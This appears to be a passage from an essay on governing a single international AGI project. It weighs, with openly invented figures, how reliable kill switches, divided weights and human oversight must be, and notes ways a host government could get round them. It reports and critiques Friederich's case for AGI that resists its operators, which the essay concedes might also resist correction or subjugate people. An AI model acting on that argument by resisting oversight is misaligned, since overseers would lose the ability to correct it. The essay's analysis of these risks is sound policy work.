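We can use the invented figures for the veil to estimate how reliable a project's checks would need to be. Suppose inspectors, shared control and removable managers make a single project much harder to capture but also slow it down, which makes it slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Life under a permanent autocracy is worth 0.25, on a scale where death is 0 and a good life is 1.

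| | Death | Permanent autocracy | Good life | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing projects | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.725 |
| Single project without checks | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.675 |
| Single project with working checks | 12% | 12% | 76% | 0.79 |

Someone who maximises expected utility would now choose the single project, although she would have rejected it without checks. But she cannot be sure that the checks will work. If they fail with probability f, and the project then becomes as dangerous as one that never had them, she should choose it only if

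(1 − f) × 0.79 + f × 0.675 > 0.725

which holds when f is below about 57%. Buchak's cautious chooser, who squares her chances, would accept a slightly higher figure of about 61%.

Checks need to work more than about half the time, because people who break the rules to seize a project are likely to be worse than managers who never had any rules. If a project whose checks failed had a 50% risk of autocracy and a 10% risk of death, its expected utility would be 0.525, and the highest acceptable chance of failure would drop from about 50% to about 25%.

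The answer also depends on how bad autocracy would be. These are the limits on the original assumption that a project whose checks fail is no worse than one without any:

| Value of life under autocracy | Highest acceptable chance that the checks fail |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 57% |
| 0 (as bad as death) | 38% |
| −0.5 | 20% |
| −1 | 12% |

A person who thinks life under autocracy is half as good as a free life loses nothing by accepting the project, even if the checks are certain to fail. Someone who thinks it is far worse than death needs checks that almost always hold. So a defender who offers checks to win over people who fear tyranny has to make them reliable enough for the people who fear it most.

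### Why the checks might fail

Before a project exists, other countries can put pressure on the United States. Forethought suggests that they could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. These threats would stop working once the project no longer needed other countries' help, and the treaty would then depend on checks that don't require outside pressure.

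Forethought's plan includes two measures meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists. First, the project would spread its data centres across the founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them down with kill switches. Second, it would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

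Kill switches and divided weights would make a sudden seizure harder, but neither is secure against a host government that has time to prepare. Half the computing power would be on American soil, where soldiers could occupy the buildings and engineers could look for ways to disable the switches. Dividing the weights protects them in storage, but a computer has to put them back together to run the model. The host could copy them then, unless the hardware can hide them from whoever holds the machines. MacAskill also thinks the United States might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips instead. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

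Oversight could fail even if nobody seizes control. Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds, which matters because people must understand a decision before they can contest it. In his example, central bank officials know more about monetary policy than politicians do, but politicians can still see whether inflation is on target, question the officials and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligent ruler, all of them would depend on overseers who could not tell whether it was doing its job, so they would tend to fail together.

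Whether a project's checks would fail independently can decide whether people should accept it. Suppose a project has three checks, each with a 60% chance of failing, and one working check is enough to keep it honest. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22%, well below the 57% limit. If the same cause would defeat all three, the chance is 60%, which is above the limit, and the project is not worth accepting.

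Critics might say that Rost reached his conclusion by judging a superintelligence by standards that democrats designed for human rulers. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks largely pass on accountability and a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. His reply shows that not everything fails the standards, but it leaves open whether people could judge a superintelligent ruler by its results, as patients judge a surgeon whose technique they cannot follow. Rost considers that possibility, but worries that such a ruler could influence the measures people use to judge it.

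His ruler is an AI system, while a single project would have human managers. They would be no smarter than their overseers, and a court could question them under oath. But if only the managers could consult a superintelligence, they could use it to prepare their answers, and the court might be at nearly as great a disadvantage as if the AI ruled directly.

The obvious remedy, and the best reply to Rost, is to give courts, legislatures and inspectors equally capable AI systems of their own. A single project makes this difficult, because if every overseer uses a model that the project built, one hidden flaw or secret loyalty could disable all the checks at once. A government could hire two companies to build models separately inside the project, but this would bring back some of the competition that the project was meant to end. Overseers could also use weaker models that they understand well,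 though these might miss what a stronger one concealed.

Power may also corrupt the people who hold it. A manager who depends on nobody hears less criticism and has less reason to listen to it, and the job would attract people who want that kind of power. Defenders can reply that frequent rotation would limit the damage, and that several governments are unlikely to appoint would-be tyrants at the same time. They can add that company founders face the same temptations with fewer people watching them. These replies are reasonable for the early years but less reassuring for a project that has to avoid bad managers for generations.

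### An AGI that would refuse its operators

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, traces the problem to obedient AI. Many researchers want AI that always tries to do what its operators intend, but Friederich thinks such systems would eventually be catastrophic even if they worked perfectly. A law might limit what a president could do with an obedient AGI, but the AGI would help him break the law if he asked. Friederich compares such an AGI to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the rules.

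He argues that the danger from misaligned AI might fall close to zero once developers learned how to align it, while the danger from obedient AI would last as long as the technology. With a 1% chance each year that somebody abuses it, the total would pass 57% after about 83 years. (People who lived out their lives before then would have lost nothing themselves, so this is not the same as a 57% chance of failure at the start.)

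His alternative is to develop AGI as an "intergenerational social project". The systems would serve society across generations without belonging to particular people. They would respect human and civil rights and resist anyone who tried to take control of them. He compares them to universities, whose norms of academic freedom help them resist powerful people, and to a constitutional court. The state would not have to own the systems. Companies could profit from them under strict public oversight, much as private firms run power grids in some countries, so several developers could take part.

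Friederich's proposal would put some of the checks inside the machines, where a corrupt manager could not dismiss them. In the invented example, if this worked and replaced the checked project's 12% risk of autocracy with an additional 12% chance of a good life, expected utility would rise from 0.79 to 0.88. People could then accept up to nine percentage points of extra risk of death and be no worse off.

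A system that can resist a tyrant might also resist the engineers who need to correct it. Friederich accepts that such systems could develop unplanned preferences, perhaps about cities or art, and expects people to go along with these freely to preserve a useful partnership. That is plausible if the preferences are mild, but developers do not yet know how to ensure this, and he acknowledges that badly chosen preferences could lead the systems to subjugate or kill people.

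He also admits that a fast programme would be dangerous if misalignment is the greater threat. Under his strategy, democracies would build AGI before other countries do, then offer its economic benefits to countries that adopt democracy and human rights. The system could do little to protect rights if it were open to dictatorships as well, but if it excluded them, they might build their own AGI without any such protections.

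The proposal is also hard to combine with interim terms. An AGI that resists every attempt to change who controls it might treat a lawful renegotiation as a coup. Its designers could tell it to accept changes that followed an agreed procedure, such as a two-thirds vote, but then a group that took over the procedure would also control the AGI. A more modest version, in Forethought's draft treaty, is to train the AI not to be loyal to any single country or person. That would leave ordinary decisions with the members while making it harder for one of them to use the AI against the rest.

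### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

When people don't know what position they will occupy, they can sign a real agreement instead of a hypothetical one. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that developers should start to collaborate early, while nobody knows who would gain most from it. But few people take a technology seriously at that stage. He suggested that developers might begin by endorsing a principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ideals. One reader commented that everybody would support this beforehand, but that whoever got ahead would probably not share.

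The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the general idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who choose a rule for hundreds of future votes cannot tell how often they will be on the losing side, so each has reason to choose a rule they could tolerate whether they win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would weigh the harm others might do them if a small group could decide against the time and trouble of getting a large group to agree. People would demand a larger majority for decisions that could do them great harm.

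For an AGI project, this supports Forethought's higher threshold for major decisions. It also suggests that it should take far fewer votes to stop a system than to launch one, since a mistaken halt would cause some delay, while a mistaken launch might kill everyone.

Uncertainty about who would win the race can make a merger acceptable to every laboratory. Suppose three laboratories face a 20% risk of killing everyone if they race and a 12% risk if they merge, and each cares only about its own share of the proceeds if they survive. If they think they are equally likely to win, racing gives each an expected share of 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%. Merging on equal terms gives each 0.88 × 1/3, or about 29%, so all three agree to merge.

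The margin is small, though. A laboratory that puts its own chance of winning above about 37% will refuse equal terms. If all three overconfidently put their chances at 50%, each will demand at least 45% of the proceeds, and no division can satisfy them all.

Laboratories could still agree to merge when one is clearly ahead, but the terms would shift towards the leader. If everyone accepts that the three laboratories' chances of winning are 60%, 20% and 20%, the leader needs at least 55% of the proceeds and the others at least 18% each. These minimum shares total about 91%, so there is a split that all three could accept. The public has no chance of winning the race but would gain from the lower risk even without a share, so the laboratories would not need to offer it one.

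In late 2026 it is still somewhat uncertain which company will win. Several strong laboratories are competing, and Bostrom thinks their leads amount to a few months. This uncertainty gives them a good reason to negotiate now, although Altman's refusal to give up OpenAI's position suggests that at least one of them expects to lose more than it gains by waiting for the others.

There is much less uncertainty about which countries could build AGI first. A Kenyan minister knows that Kenya is very unlikely to, and an American senator knows that the United States might. Americans and Chinese know which side they would be on, which may be why they showed the weakest support for international authority in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. An agreement they negotiated now would probably reflect the advantages they already have.

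Longer agreements restore some of the uncertainty. An American who expects a project to last a century cannot know whether her grandchildren will be friends or enemies of the government that runs it. An interim arrangement of five years is easier to live with, but governments will bargain over it with their present strength in mind. A permanent one gives them more reason to be fair, because nobody can see that far ahead, though its mistakes would be much harder to correct.

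Neither major US party knows who will be president in 2029. A Republican who gives the current president control of a single project may also be giving it to a Democratic successor, and a Democrat who hopes to inherit it may see it pass to another Republican. Both have a selfish reason to want limits on the project while they can still get them. Those limits would mostly protect Americans from their own government, so people elsewhere would also need a treaty.
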